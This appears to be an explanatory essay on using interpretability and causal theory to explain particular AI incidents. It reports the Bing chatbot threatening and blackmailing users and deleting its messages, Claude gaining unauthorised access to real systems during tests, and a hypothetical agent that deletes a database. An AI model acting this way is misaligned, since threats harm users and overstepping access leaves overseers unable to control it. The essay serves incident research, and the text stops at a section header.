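# Explaining past AI incidents from model internals, as a test of interpretability

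## What an AI incident is and what interpretability can inspect

In early February 2023 Microsoft opened a new version of its search engine, Bing, to a limited group of users, with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Within days the chatbot was producing text that neither company had intended. It called itself Sydney, a codename Microsoft had used internally. It told Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany who had posted its hidden rules on Twitter, that he was "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It wrote "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you" to the philosopher Seth Lazar and then deleted its messages, according to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*. Fortune (2023) reported that it professed love for the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose and told him he was not happily married.

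About a week after the launch, Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive, or let users provoke it into a tone its designers had not wanted. It said this was because a very long chat can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and because the model sometimes mirrors the user's tone. Both reasons may well be right, but they describe conditions under which Bing tended to go wrong and don't explain why one user got a threat and another a declaration of love. TIME remarked that even the computer scientists who built such systems knew "startlingly little about how they work".

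Finding what inside a model produced its words during an incident is a task for interpretability, the study of what AI models learn and why they behave as they do. A good answer would be an incident-level explanation, an account of why this model produced this behaviour in this context, as opposed to why models tend to produce it.

### From context to output

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it computes these probabilities. Training sets them, first using a vast body of text and then using examples and ratings of the behaviour the developer wants. Ordinary use doesn't normally change them, so two people who talk to the same version of a model get the same weights.

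They differ in their context, which is all the text and data the model processes when it produces an output. Users see only part of it. The company that offers the product, called the operator, usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. Microsoft's system prompt for Bing included the name Sydney and an instruction to keep it private. Bing's web search results also went into the context. When von Hagen asked Bing what it knew about him, those results evidently included his own tweet about its rules.

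Nearly all current language models share a design called the transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out its computation in a form that shows where an investigator can look. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to them in two steps. An attention module brings in information from other positions in the context, and a so-called multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms what is at each position. If $h_0(x)$ stands for the starting vectors of a context $x$, the state after $\ell$ layers is, leaving aside some rescaling,

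$$h_\ell(x) = h_0(x) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k(x) + \text{MLP}_k(x)\right),$$

where the two terms in the bracket are what layer $k$ writes. These intermediate numbers are the activations. Weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, whereas activations belong to one context. And because the state is a running sum, researchers can ask how much a particular component contributed to it.

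At the end of the stack the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ is a setting that whoever runs the model chooses. A low value concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. Sampling then picks one token at random according to these probabilities, the software appends it to the context, and the whole computation runs again for the next one. The probability of a complete reply $y_1,\dots,y_n$ is therefore a product,

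$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The same model can give different replies to the same context, so an investigator may fail to reproduce an incident that did happen. Suppose a model gives a hostile reply to a particular context 2 per cent of the time. An investigator who reruns it 20 times has about a 67 per cent chance of seeing no hostility ($0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$), and would be wrong to conclude that the original report was false. Each part of a reply also depends on what came before it. Once a chatbot has written one threat, that threat becomes part of the context for the next sentence and makes further threats more likely. Some of what looks like a settled disposition in a transcript may therefore result from one unlikely random choice early in the reply.

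Many recent models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Its tokens are sampled and added to the context like any others, so they can influence what follows. A reader can see from the chain of thought what the model wrote before acting, but this may or may not match the computation behind the action. When a model works as an agent, software runs the commands it writes and adds the results to the context. By the end of a long task, most of the context can be text that the model wrote or fetched.

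### What counts as an incident

Several bodies keep records of AI incidents, but they define the term differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025, and adopts a working one that covers both real-world harm and near misses. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts only actual harm as an incident and calls potential harm a hazard in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists the harms that count: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment.

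The AI Incident Database, a public archive, includes near harms only if something outside the system prevented the damage (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). A robot's dangerous movement is a near harm if a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. The database lists Bing's threats as *Incident 503*, dated 14 February 2023, and names von Hagen and Lazar among those allegedly harmed, along with Microsoft and OpenAI.

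Atherton and McGregor also give editors a causal test, which is to judge whether the specific harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. This test is sensible for a registry, but it treats the system as a single unit, and an incident-level explanation has to cover what happened inside it. Everyone agrees that Lazar would not have received the threat without Bing, but there is dispute about what made the chatbot write it.

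For that purpose, it is useful to define an incident slightly more broadly than the registries do, as a specific, dated episode in which a model's behaviour caused or risked harm, or drew wide notice. The last condition covers Roose's conversation, which may have injured nobody but needs explaining as much as the threats do. It matters more that the episode is specific and dated, because a general complaint that chatbots flatter their users gives researchers no single context to examine, and so no particular output to explain.

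The setting of an incident also matters. Bing's threats occurred in customer deployment, where the public was using a released product. Other incidents occur in internal use, when a developer's own staff use a model. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some of these, including one in which Claude, the company's model, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Others occur in evaluations, the tests that developers and outside institutes run to measure what a model can or will do.

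The best-documented incidents of 2026 happened in evaluations that reached real systems, not in customer use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four of them, all cases of unauthorised access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports another, a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which 9 of 43 runs affected real people and organisations. Atherton and McGregor normally exclude failures that stay inside testing, which these did not. The OECD's automated monitor also has an entry on Claude's breaches, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

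An explanation from one setting may not carry over to another. In all of these cybersecurity tests, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released models. In the four access cases, Claude's instructions also described a simulation with no internet connection, a statement that a customer's context would not contain. If that statement partly caused the model's behavior, the explanation may have little bearing on the product, even though it holds for the test.

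### White-box work, black-box work and features

An investigator with black-box access to a model has only its inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access also has its weights and activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adds a grey level for the common case of a company that deploys another firm's model and has the logs and system prompts but not the weights. It also counts training data as part of white-box access, which most interpretability researchers do not. A developer with white-box access can still investigate an incident using only black-box methods, such as editing a transcript and running the model again.

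Barez and colleagues set two conditions for mechanistic interpretability. The analysis must engage with a model's internals, and it must support causal claims through intervention, for instance by deleting or altering an activation and observing the effect on the output. Finding information in the activations does not meet the second condition, because a model can carry information that does not affect what it writes.

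Single neurons, each one number in the activations, are often hard to interpret because many respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions and so has to spread them over shared neurons. Researchers have therefore turned to features, which are patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts people can recognise. In the simplest version, a feature is a direction $\phi$ in the space of activations. The product $\phi^\top h(x)$ measures how strongly the feature is present in a context, and an activation is approximately a weighted sum of such directions, $h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$.

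Nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations, is one way to find them. It first expands an activation $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $f$ and then tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d.$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. In the standard version, training minimises

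$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

with the columns of $W_d$ held to a fixed length. The first term rewards faithful rebuilding, and the second charges for every unit of feature strength, which pushes most of the list to zero. What remains for any one activation is a short set of active features. Researchers, or a language model working for them, then read the passages that activate each feature most strongly and give it a label.

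The label is a hypothesis, which researchers test by raising or suppressing the feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the label implies. Even if it does, the model may represent the same concept in other ways. Barez and colleagues make this point about a direction researchers found that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests. They add that many of the features sparse autoencoders extract may be illusory or have no causal role.

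Features describe what a model represents at some point in its computation. A circuit is a subset of the model's components or features, along with the connections between them, that together produce some behaviour. Most early work on circuits explained how a model performs a type of task, such as working out which person in a sentence is the indirect object. Newer work traces how features lead to a model's decision on one particular input, which is much closer to what explaining an incident requires. But these methods mostly explain the choice of a single token, and a threat or an unauthorised action unfolds over many tokens.

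Interpretability researchers have long judged their progress largely by the features and circuits they find. The milestones in Barez and colleagues' survey of the field are mostly of this kind. In 2014 researchers showed that the early layers of an image network detect edges. Soon afterwards others found single neurons that tracked quotation marks and line lengths in text. Work on language models then produced named circuits, and by mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from large models. These are real discoveries, but Barez and colleagues object that researchers often check them by "intuitive plausibility rather than rigorous testing". A catalogue of features also doesn't show which of them, if any, mattered in a given conversation. Researchers disagree about whether explaining incidents would be a better measure of progress.

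### Three questions about any incident

The evidence on incidents falls under three questions. They are separable, in that an investigator can answer one and remain ignorant about the others.

1. Which parts of the context mattered? In Bing's case the candidates include the system prompt, the search results, the length of the chat and the user's tone. An investigator can change one of them and run the model again, which takes no access to the internals. Input attribution methods instead estimate how much each token influenced the output, though Barez and colleagues warn that different methods can give substantially different answers for the same output. Microsoft's explanation of 2023 belongs under this question, and it stopped there.

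2. What internal state carried the behaviour? Just before the threat to Lazar, the activations might have represented hostility, or a fictional character, or something with no ready name. Finding out takes white-box access, and then an intervention to show that the reply would have changed without that state.

3. What in training created the tendency? Another model might answer the same context politely, so part of the cause must lie in how this one came by its weights. Training-data attribution looks for the examples responsible, either by searching the training text for matching passages or by estimating how the output would shift if a given example had counted for more or less. Barez and colleagues note that many of these methods pass over the internal computation entirely. They could identify the documents that made a chatbot prone to threats and still leave unknown what was active in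 the model when it wrote one.

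## What it takes to explain a single output

Microsoft's statement that very long chats could confuse Bing was a claim about a tendency. Philosophers call this type causation: one kind of event tends to bring about another. Actual causation, also called token causation, holds between particular events. Halpern (2015) illustrates the difference with smoking in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer is about type causation, while the claim that David's 30 years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year is about actual causation. The first claim is true even if David's cancer came from something else. Similarly, long chats may well make chatbots hostile, but the length of the chat may have had nothing to do with the threat to Seth Lazar.

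### Causes of one event

The usual test for actual causation in law and philosophy is the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. It works in most cases but fails in a well-known example that Halpern retells. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw. The but-for test therefore wrongly implies that her throw didn't cause the bottle to shatter.

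Language models contain backups like Billy. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues reported that certain attention components in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, supply the name when the model completes a sentence with an indirect object. When the researchers disabled those components, others took over much of their function. An investigator who disables a component, sees the same output and concludes that the component did nothing may be making the same mistake as someone who clears Suzy.

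Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, deal with such cases by writing the situation down as a causal model. It consists of variables and structural equations, each of which gives the value of one variable as a function of others. The investigator then asks the but-for question while holding some of the variables fixed. In Halpern's 2015 version, $X = x$ is an actual cause of an outcome $\varphi$ under three conditions:

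1. Both $X = x$ and $\varphi$ actually happened.
2. There is some other value $x'$, and some set of variables $W$ with actual values $w$, such that setting $X$ to $x'$ while freezing $W$ at $w$ makes $\varphi$ false.
3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the first two conditions.

Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. No comparable test shows that Billy's throw was a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether he throws or not.

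Transformers suit this analysis unusually well. An investigator with white-box access knows the structural equations exactly, because they are the model's own computation, and can freeze any activation at its value from the original run. To test a component that has a backup, the investigator can disable the component while holding the backup at its original activation. Halpern's definition also gives a reason to test deletions in combination. If a system prompt and a user both ask for a hostile persona, and either request would be enough, deleting only one doesn't change the output. The definition then treats the two requests together as the cause, and each as part of it.

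Philosophers have not settled on a definition of actual causation. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions by far the most influential, and counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one. But anything that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, so the disagreement matters less than it might seem.

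The choice of variables is a bigger problem for interpretability. Halpern and Pearl accept that an event can count as a cause in one causal model and not in another that differs only slightly. They regard this as a strength, because it shifts the argument to which model better represents the situation. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, conclude that judgments of actual causation are subjective. If one team describes a language model in terms of attention components and another describes it in terms of features, they could name different causes for the same sentence without either being mistaken. Investigators explaining an incident should therefore state which variables they considered.

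### Why this output and not another

"Why did Bing threaten Lazar?" is several questions, depending on what alternative the asker has in mind. Peter Lipton, a philosopher of science, argued in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that people who ask why something happened usually have such an alternative in mind, which he called the foil. A good answer cites a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. In one of his examples, Jones has paresis, a late complication that only a small share of people with syphilis develop. Jones's syphilis explains why he has paresis and Smith, who never had syphilis, does not, but it doesn't explain why Jones has paresis and Doe, who also had syphilis, does not.

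Bing's threat to Lazar can have two correct explanations, depending on what it is compared with. Bing threatened Lazar but declared its love to Kevin Roose. If both men used the same version of Bing, the weights and the Sydney instructions cannot explain the difference, which must come from what the men typed, what the searches returned, or random sampling. But if the question is why Bing threatened Lazar when another chatbot would have stayed polite in the same conversation, the context cannot explain the difference and the weights may.

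The same idea applies to single tokens. From the sampling formula, the odds between a token $i$ and a foil $j$ are

$$\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{T}.$$

To explain why a reply continued with "blackmail" when "help" was also possible, a researcher needs to find only the components that affected the two words' scores differently. The researcher can ignore components that raised both scores equally, which narrows the search a good deal because many components affect the scores of all plausible words alike.

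What counts as an explanation also depends on what the person asking already knows. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in the second part of *Causes and Explanations*, borrow an example about Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows about his job needs to hear how asbestos fibres cause cancer, but someone who already knows that needs to hear about his job. A Bing user who had never seen the system prompt would have learned a lot from reading it. Microsoft's engineers already had the prompt but lacked an account of what the model did with it.

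### Representation and use

Such an account would be a mechanistic explanation. The standard definition, from Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver's *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), describes mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a starting condition to an end. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) place interpretability in this tradition in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They say a mechanistic explanation shows how a regularity arises from the causal interactions of the parts, rather than only describing it. A mechanistic explanation of Bing's tendency to go wrong after 15 questions, which is such a regularity, would identify the parts of the network that respond to a long chat and trace how their activity leads to hostile words.

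Williams and colleagues also argue that there is more than one valid way to divide up a network. Biologists can find mechanisms in cells, organs and whole organisms. By the same reasoning, an explanation in terms of features can be as mechanistic as one in terms of neurons, and the better choice depends on what the investigator wants to predict or change.

The definition of a mechanism refers to what happens regularly, but a model's mechanism for producing threats may have played no part in a particular threat. To explain that threat, investigators have to show that the mechanism's parts were active in that context and that the output depended on them.

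It is much easier to show that a model represented a concept than to explain a single output. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether the concept is present. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's 2023 paper, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used probes to predict whether a statement was true. As Williams and colleagues recount, the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes generalised poorly, and that a state carrying information counts as a belief only if the system uses it to drive behaviour appropriate to its content. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built better datasets and altered the activations directly to test whether the outputs changed accordingly.

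Suppose a probe detects the concept of a threat in Bing's activations from just before it wrote to Lazar. The concept would probably also be present if the chatbot were about to calm an angry user or decline to write something menacing, so detecting it hardly distinguishes a model about to threaten someone from one about to avoid doing so. Suppressing the concept and seeing the threat disappear would be much better evidence.

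It would still not be conclusive, because such edits usually have side effects. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) edited the weights of GPT2-XL to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They worked out how 75 sentences that placed the museum in Paris would have read if the edited model had written them. Only 54.6 per cent of the new versions mentioned Rome, and many changed in unrelated ways. In one, a museum founded in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre became one founded in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. This editing method was the most precise of those they tested. So if suppressing a "hostility" feature removes a threat, the investigator should check what else the suppression removed.

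### The probability that one sentence made the difference

Even a clean edit leaves a problem with chance. If the investigator deletes a sentence from the prompt, reruns the model and gets no threat, the deletion may be responsible, or the sampling may simply have gone differently. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show how much one can still conclude. Let $x$ mean that the sentence was in the prompt, $x'$ that it was not, and $y$ that the behaviour occurred. The probability of necessity is

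$$PN = P(Y_{x'} = \text{false} \mid x, y),$$

the probability that the behaviour would not have occurred without the sentence, given that the sentence was there and the behaviour did occur. Nobody can observe this directly, since no single run happens both with the sentence and without it. But if the investigator controls which runs contain the sentence, so that nothing else differs systematically between them, the two rates of the behaviour set limits. With $r_1$ for the rate when the sentence is present and $r_0$ for the rate when it is absent, they are

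$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{r_1 - r_0}{r_1}\right) \le PN \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{1 - r_0}{r_1}\right).$$

In an invented case, a model performs an unauthorised action in 30 per cent of runs with a certain sentence in the prompt and 3 per cent without it. When the action occurs in a run with the sentence, the probability that it would not have occurred without the sentence is between 0.90 and 1. If the sampling can go 100 equally likely ways, 30 of them lead to the action with the sentence and 3 without it. If all 3 are among the 30, the other 27 would have turned out differently without the sentence, so the lower limit is $(0.30 - 0.03)/0.30 = 0.90$. If none of the 3 is among the 30, all 30 would have turned out differently, so the upper limit is 1.

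With rates of 2 per cent and 1 per cent, the lower limit is only 0.50. The sentence still doubles the rate, but the investigator can guarantee only even odds that it was needed for any particular occurrence. The lower limit depends on the ratio of the two rates. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a relative risk above 2 before holding someone responsible, which fits the legal standard of "more probable than not".

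The same data also bound the probability of sufficiency, which Tian and Pearl define as the probability that adding the factor would produce the outcome in a case where both were absent. In the 30 and 3 per cent example, it lies between 0.28 and 0.31. So although the sentence was very probably necessary on the occasion when the action occurred, adding it to a run that lacked both would usually not produce the action. Tian and Pearl link necessity to explaining a specific event and sufficiency to general tendencies, and hold that an adequate explanation should account for both.

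Rates from the wrong population can mislead. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a man who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which alone would suggest a probability of necessity of only 0.125. But among people who chose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users died. Combining the two sets of figures gives a probability of 1. Terminally ill patients had avoided the drug, and everyone who chose to take it and died would have lived without it. Averages over many users' chats can mislead in a similar way, because people who type a certain sentence may differ in other ways from people who don't. Rerunning the incident's own context with only that sentence changed avoids this problem.

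The limits can be wide, and further assumptions narrow them. If the sentence can never prevent the action, a condition called monotonicity, the probability of necessity equals the lower limit. Monotonicity is hard to defend for long texts, though, since a small change in the prompt can change everything after it. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the limits using partial knowledge of the causal structure.

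### The same luck in a different context

One way to explain a single output is to keep the random numbers from the original run and change only the context. This gives a counterfactual, which is what would have happened on the original occasion if the context had been different. Ravfogel and colleagues stress that this differs from an ordinary rerun with an edited prompt, which is an intervention and draws new random numbers.

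The Gumbel-max method separates the luck from the rest of the computation. For every token $i$ it takes the model's score, adds a random number $g_i$ from a bell-like, lopsided distribution named after the mathematician Emil Gumbel, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$y_t = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i),$$

where each $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. This produces exactly the same probabilities as the usual sampling formula. But once the values $g_i$ are fixed, nothing random remains. One can edit the context, recompute the scores, add the old $g_i$ and see which token wins.

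Chatzi, Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, did this with two small open models. Their software stores the state of the random number generator at each token. Reusing the initial seed isn't enough, because an edited text may have a different number of tokens, and later tokens would then get different random numbers. In one test, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and ends up alone and full of regret. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence. An ordinary rerun diverged from the original after a few words. With the old random numbers, the next part of the story matched the original word for word, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. Renaming the ship also changed the ending.

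So the captain's name was a but-for cause of the sad ending, but it explains almost nothing, because many other trivial changes would also have altered the ending. Investigators of long outputs should expect to find many such causes. A factor becomes interesting if it also changes how often the behaviour occurs over many runs.

Counterfactuals can also reveal effects that overall figures don't show. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 invent census records, and among 114 of them the median income was the same for men and women. Yet changing the sex to female left the income the same or lowered it for most of the men, and changing it to male left the income the same or raised it for most of the women.

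Few logs of real incidents are likely to contain the sampler's random state, so Ravfogel and colleagues infer it from the text. At each position, they draw a random winning total for the token that actually appeared, draw lower totals for all other tokens, and subtract the model's scores to recover possible values of $g_i$. Many values fit the same text, so the method produces a probability distribution over counterfactual replies. The share of sampled replies that lack the behaviour would estimate the probability of necessity.

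### Why the answer depends on the noise model

That estimate rests on an assumption that no amount of output data can test. One of the other ways to turn probabilities into a choice is to line the options up in a fixed order between 0 and 1, give each an interval as long as its probability, and pick the option whose interval contains a single random number.

Oberst and Sontag's 2019 paper on medical treatment, *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, gives an example with four options. Their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and option 2 occurs. What would have occurred if the probabilities had been 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50? If a random number selects the option from intervals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the answer is certainly option 3. If the last two intervals are swapped, it is certainly option 4. Under Gumbel-max noise, option 2 would have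 occurred again with a probability of about 0.77, and otherwise option 4. All three methods have the same output probabilities as each other, both before and after the change, so no experiment on the outputs can distinguish them.

Oberst and Sontag defend Gumbel-max noise because it has a property they call counterfactual stability, meaning that the outcome switches to another option only if the change raised that option's probability by a larger factor than it raised the original's. This rules out the switch to option 3, which had become less likely while option 2 had not. Ravfogel and colleagues add that Gumbel noise is the only kind that fits if each option is assumed to get a fixed score plus independent noise and the highest total wins. But they admit that other methods also have the stability property and can give different counterfactuals. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model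 Agents* (2025) points out that, as a side effect, the method always raises the probability of the token that actually appeared. This is awkward if an edit changes what a token means, such as when "B" now stands for a different option in a list.

One can often look up how a given system's software samples. But if it used intervals, the true counterfactual could depend on how somebody had numbered the vocabulary, and that numbering explains nothing about the model's behaviour.

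How much the noise model matters depends on the rates. The table compares two extreme assumptions about a behaviour that either occurs or doesn't. One is that the same random draw determines the outcome with and without the sentence, and the other is that the two outcomes depend on independent draws.

| Rate with the sentence | Rate without it | Limits on the probability of necessity | Single draw | Independent draws |
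|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 0.90 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 2% | 1% | 0.50 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.33 to 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.9999 |

The choice of noise model hardly matters when a sentence raises the behaviour's rate tenfold, but the answer depends entirely on the noise model when the behaviour is rare and the sentence has no effect on its rate. Reporting the limits is therefore safer than reporting a single counterfactual.

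### A one-in-10,000 output

The last row of the table is the hardest case for incident-level explanation. Suppose a chatbot gives a vicious reply once in 10,000 runs of an ordinary context. Nothing is broken, and none of the edits investigators make to the context changes the rate much. Newspapers report one such reply, and the investigators have to explain why it happened.

It is easy to explain why somebody got such a reply, since about 100 people will over a million conversations of this kind. Investigators may also be able to identify where the reply went wrong. Perhaps the model gave an early word a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a vicious continuation followed that word one time in ten. They would still have to explain why sampling picked the unlikely word on this occasion.

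On one view, chance is part of the explanation. The philosopher Peter Railton argued for this in 1978, disagreeing with Carl Hempel, who had required a statistical explanation to show that the event was to be expected. Hempel's requirement leaves improbable events without an explanation. Railton held that to explain why a radioactive nucleus decayed in a certain period, one derives the probability of decay from the physical mechanism and adds that the decay occurred. For the chatbot, the explanation would be how the weights and the context gave the reply a probability of 1 in 10,000, plus the fact that sampling produced it. A developer who has this explanation can stop looking for a trigger and work on lowering the rate.

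The opposing view is that only the probability can be explained, because the same weights and context also produced 9,999 acceptable replies and so cannot explain why the model gave the vicious one instead. David Lewis's essay *Causal Explanation* (1986) takes a position in between. Lewis thought one could explain a chance event by describing its causal history, but could not explain why it happened rather than the alternative. Lipton's condition leads to much the same result, since the vicious reply and a polite one share their entire history up to the random draw.

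Tian and Pearl observe that their use of counterfactuals to guide decisions assumes fixed background conditions, and that quantum mechanics violates this assumption because its randomness is intrinsic. A chatbot differs from a nucleus here because its random numbers usually come from a deterministic program. If someone had saved the program's state, an investigator could name the exact number that led to the unlikely word, which would complete the causal story. But the number has nothing to do with viciousness, and knowing it would not help anyone predict or prevent the next such reply. The useful question about an incident is why the probability was 1 in 10,000 and not 1 in 10 million, and investigators can pursue that question on either view.

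The claim that an output was due to chance needs evidence. A reply that occurs once in 10,000 conversations overall might occur in 30 per cent of runs of the context that produced it, in which case something in that context is the main cause. An investigator can distinguish this from chance only by rerunning that exact context. If the rate there is also 1 in 10,000, the investigator needs about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the reply at least once.

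## What investigators need and what is usually missing

Investigators can rerun the exact context of an incident only if somebody kept it, along with the model that processed it. A full reconstruction needs:

- the exact weights;
- the full context, including the system prompt, the outputs of any tools and anything the software carried over from earlier sessions as memory;
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, and the seed, which is the number that starts off the random number generator;
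- the serving software, which runs the model and handles many users' requests at once;
- the training records, including the data, the versions of the model saved along the way and the scores its outputs received.

Investigators most need the weights and the context, because a transformer's activations depend on nothing else, apart from small rounding differences. With both, investigators can run the recorded text back through the model and recompute the activations for every word. They don't need the random seed for this, because the recorded text already contains the results of the random choices. The seed matters for working out what the same random draws would have produced in a different context. If the weights or the context are missing, investigators can study only the internals of something similar to the incident.

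### Lost and locked weights

The companies with the most capable models mostly sell access to them and keep the weights private. An outsider can still send such a model new inputs, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the provider may silently update or retire it before anyone investigates. If a rerun produces a harmless output, the outsider can't tell whether the original output was a fluke, part of the context is missing or the company has replaced the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to supply "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties an output to the model version, configuration, retrieved documents and serving setup behind it.

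In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models and, from then on, of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models, users' attachment to them and the possibility that models have interests. The commitment helps future investigators only if Anthropic gives them access, which it hasn't promised to do. It also need not cover a checkpoint (a version saved during training) that the company tests briefly and then drops. Published weights are less likely to be lost, since anyone can keep a copy.

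Without the weights, an investigator can study a surrogate, another model chosen or trained to behave like the original. Findings from the surrogate's internals are hypotheses about the original, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun list as an open problem that there is no principled way to state how uncertain these hypotheses are.

### Gaps in the context

Most people learn about a chatbot's bad behaviour from screenshots, which usually leave out the system prompt, the search results, the earlier part of the chat and any reasoning the product hides from its users. The company may hold all of this, but the chat is private, and the user or the company may delete it. Retrieved documents also change, so someone who repeats Bing's searches today will not get the pages that Bing retrieved in February 2023. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the assembled context as the second most perishable kind of evidence,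 after the contents of the processor's memory. The context is usually lost when the request ends, unless the serving software logs it.

Compaction makes incidents involving AI agents on long tasks harder to reconstruct. When the context approaches its maximum length, the software replaces the older part with a summary, often written by the model itself. Suppose a user tells an agent not to touch a live database, the summary omits this, and the agent later deletes the database. An investigator who reads only the full log will conclude that the model disregarded an instruction, although the instruction was no longer in its context. If the investigator reads only the final context, they won't discover that the user ever gave the instruction. An accurate reconstruction needs the full log, the final context, and a record of when each compaction took place.

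If part of the context is missing, investigators can guess what it was and test which guesses reproduce the behaviour. A guess that works shows one way the incident could have happened, but others may work equally well. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore recommends that developers and deployers retain specific information and give it to investigators on request.

### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same output

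As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the sampling formula puts all the probability on the highest-scoring token. The same context should then always produce the same reply, but it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by Morph, which sells code-editing models, cites a test in which 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real computers make much smaller errors of the same kind, and a language model computes a huge number of sums for each token.

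Rounding would give the same result every time if the order of addition never changed. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributed the changes in order to varying server load. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch changes how the software divides up its sums. The lab rejected the common theory that the order varies because parallel parts of a processor finish at unpredictable times, pointing out that a typical pass through a language model contains no operation sensitive to such timing (reported in Willison, 2025).

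Other people's requests can therefore change a reply. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply follows from that choice. By the but-for test, a stranger's request to the same server could be a cause of a chatbot's threat, but it would explain as little as the captain's name did in the story about Lyra.

Developers can remove this source of variation if they accept some overhead. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which builds on Thinking Machines Lab's work, describes serving software that replaces the sensitive operations with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size. Morph reports a 100 per cent match between runs with such operations, and an overhead of about 34 per cent. Without such operations, even a developer that saved the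 weights, the context and the seed may fail to reproduce an incident word for word. It can still measure how often the behaviour occurs, because such small numerical errors should barely change the rate.

### How many reruns it takes

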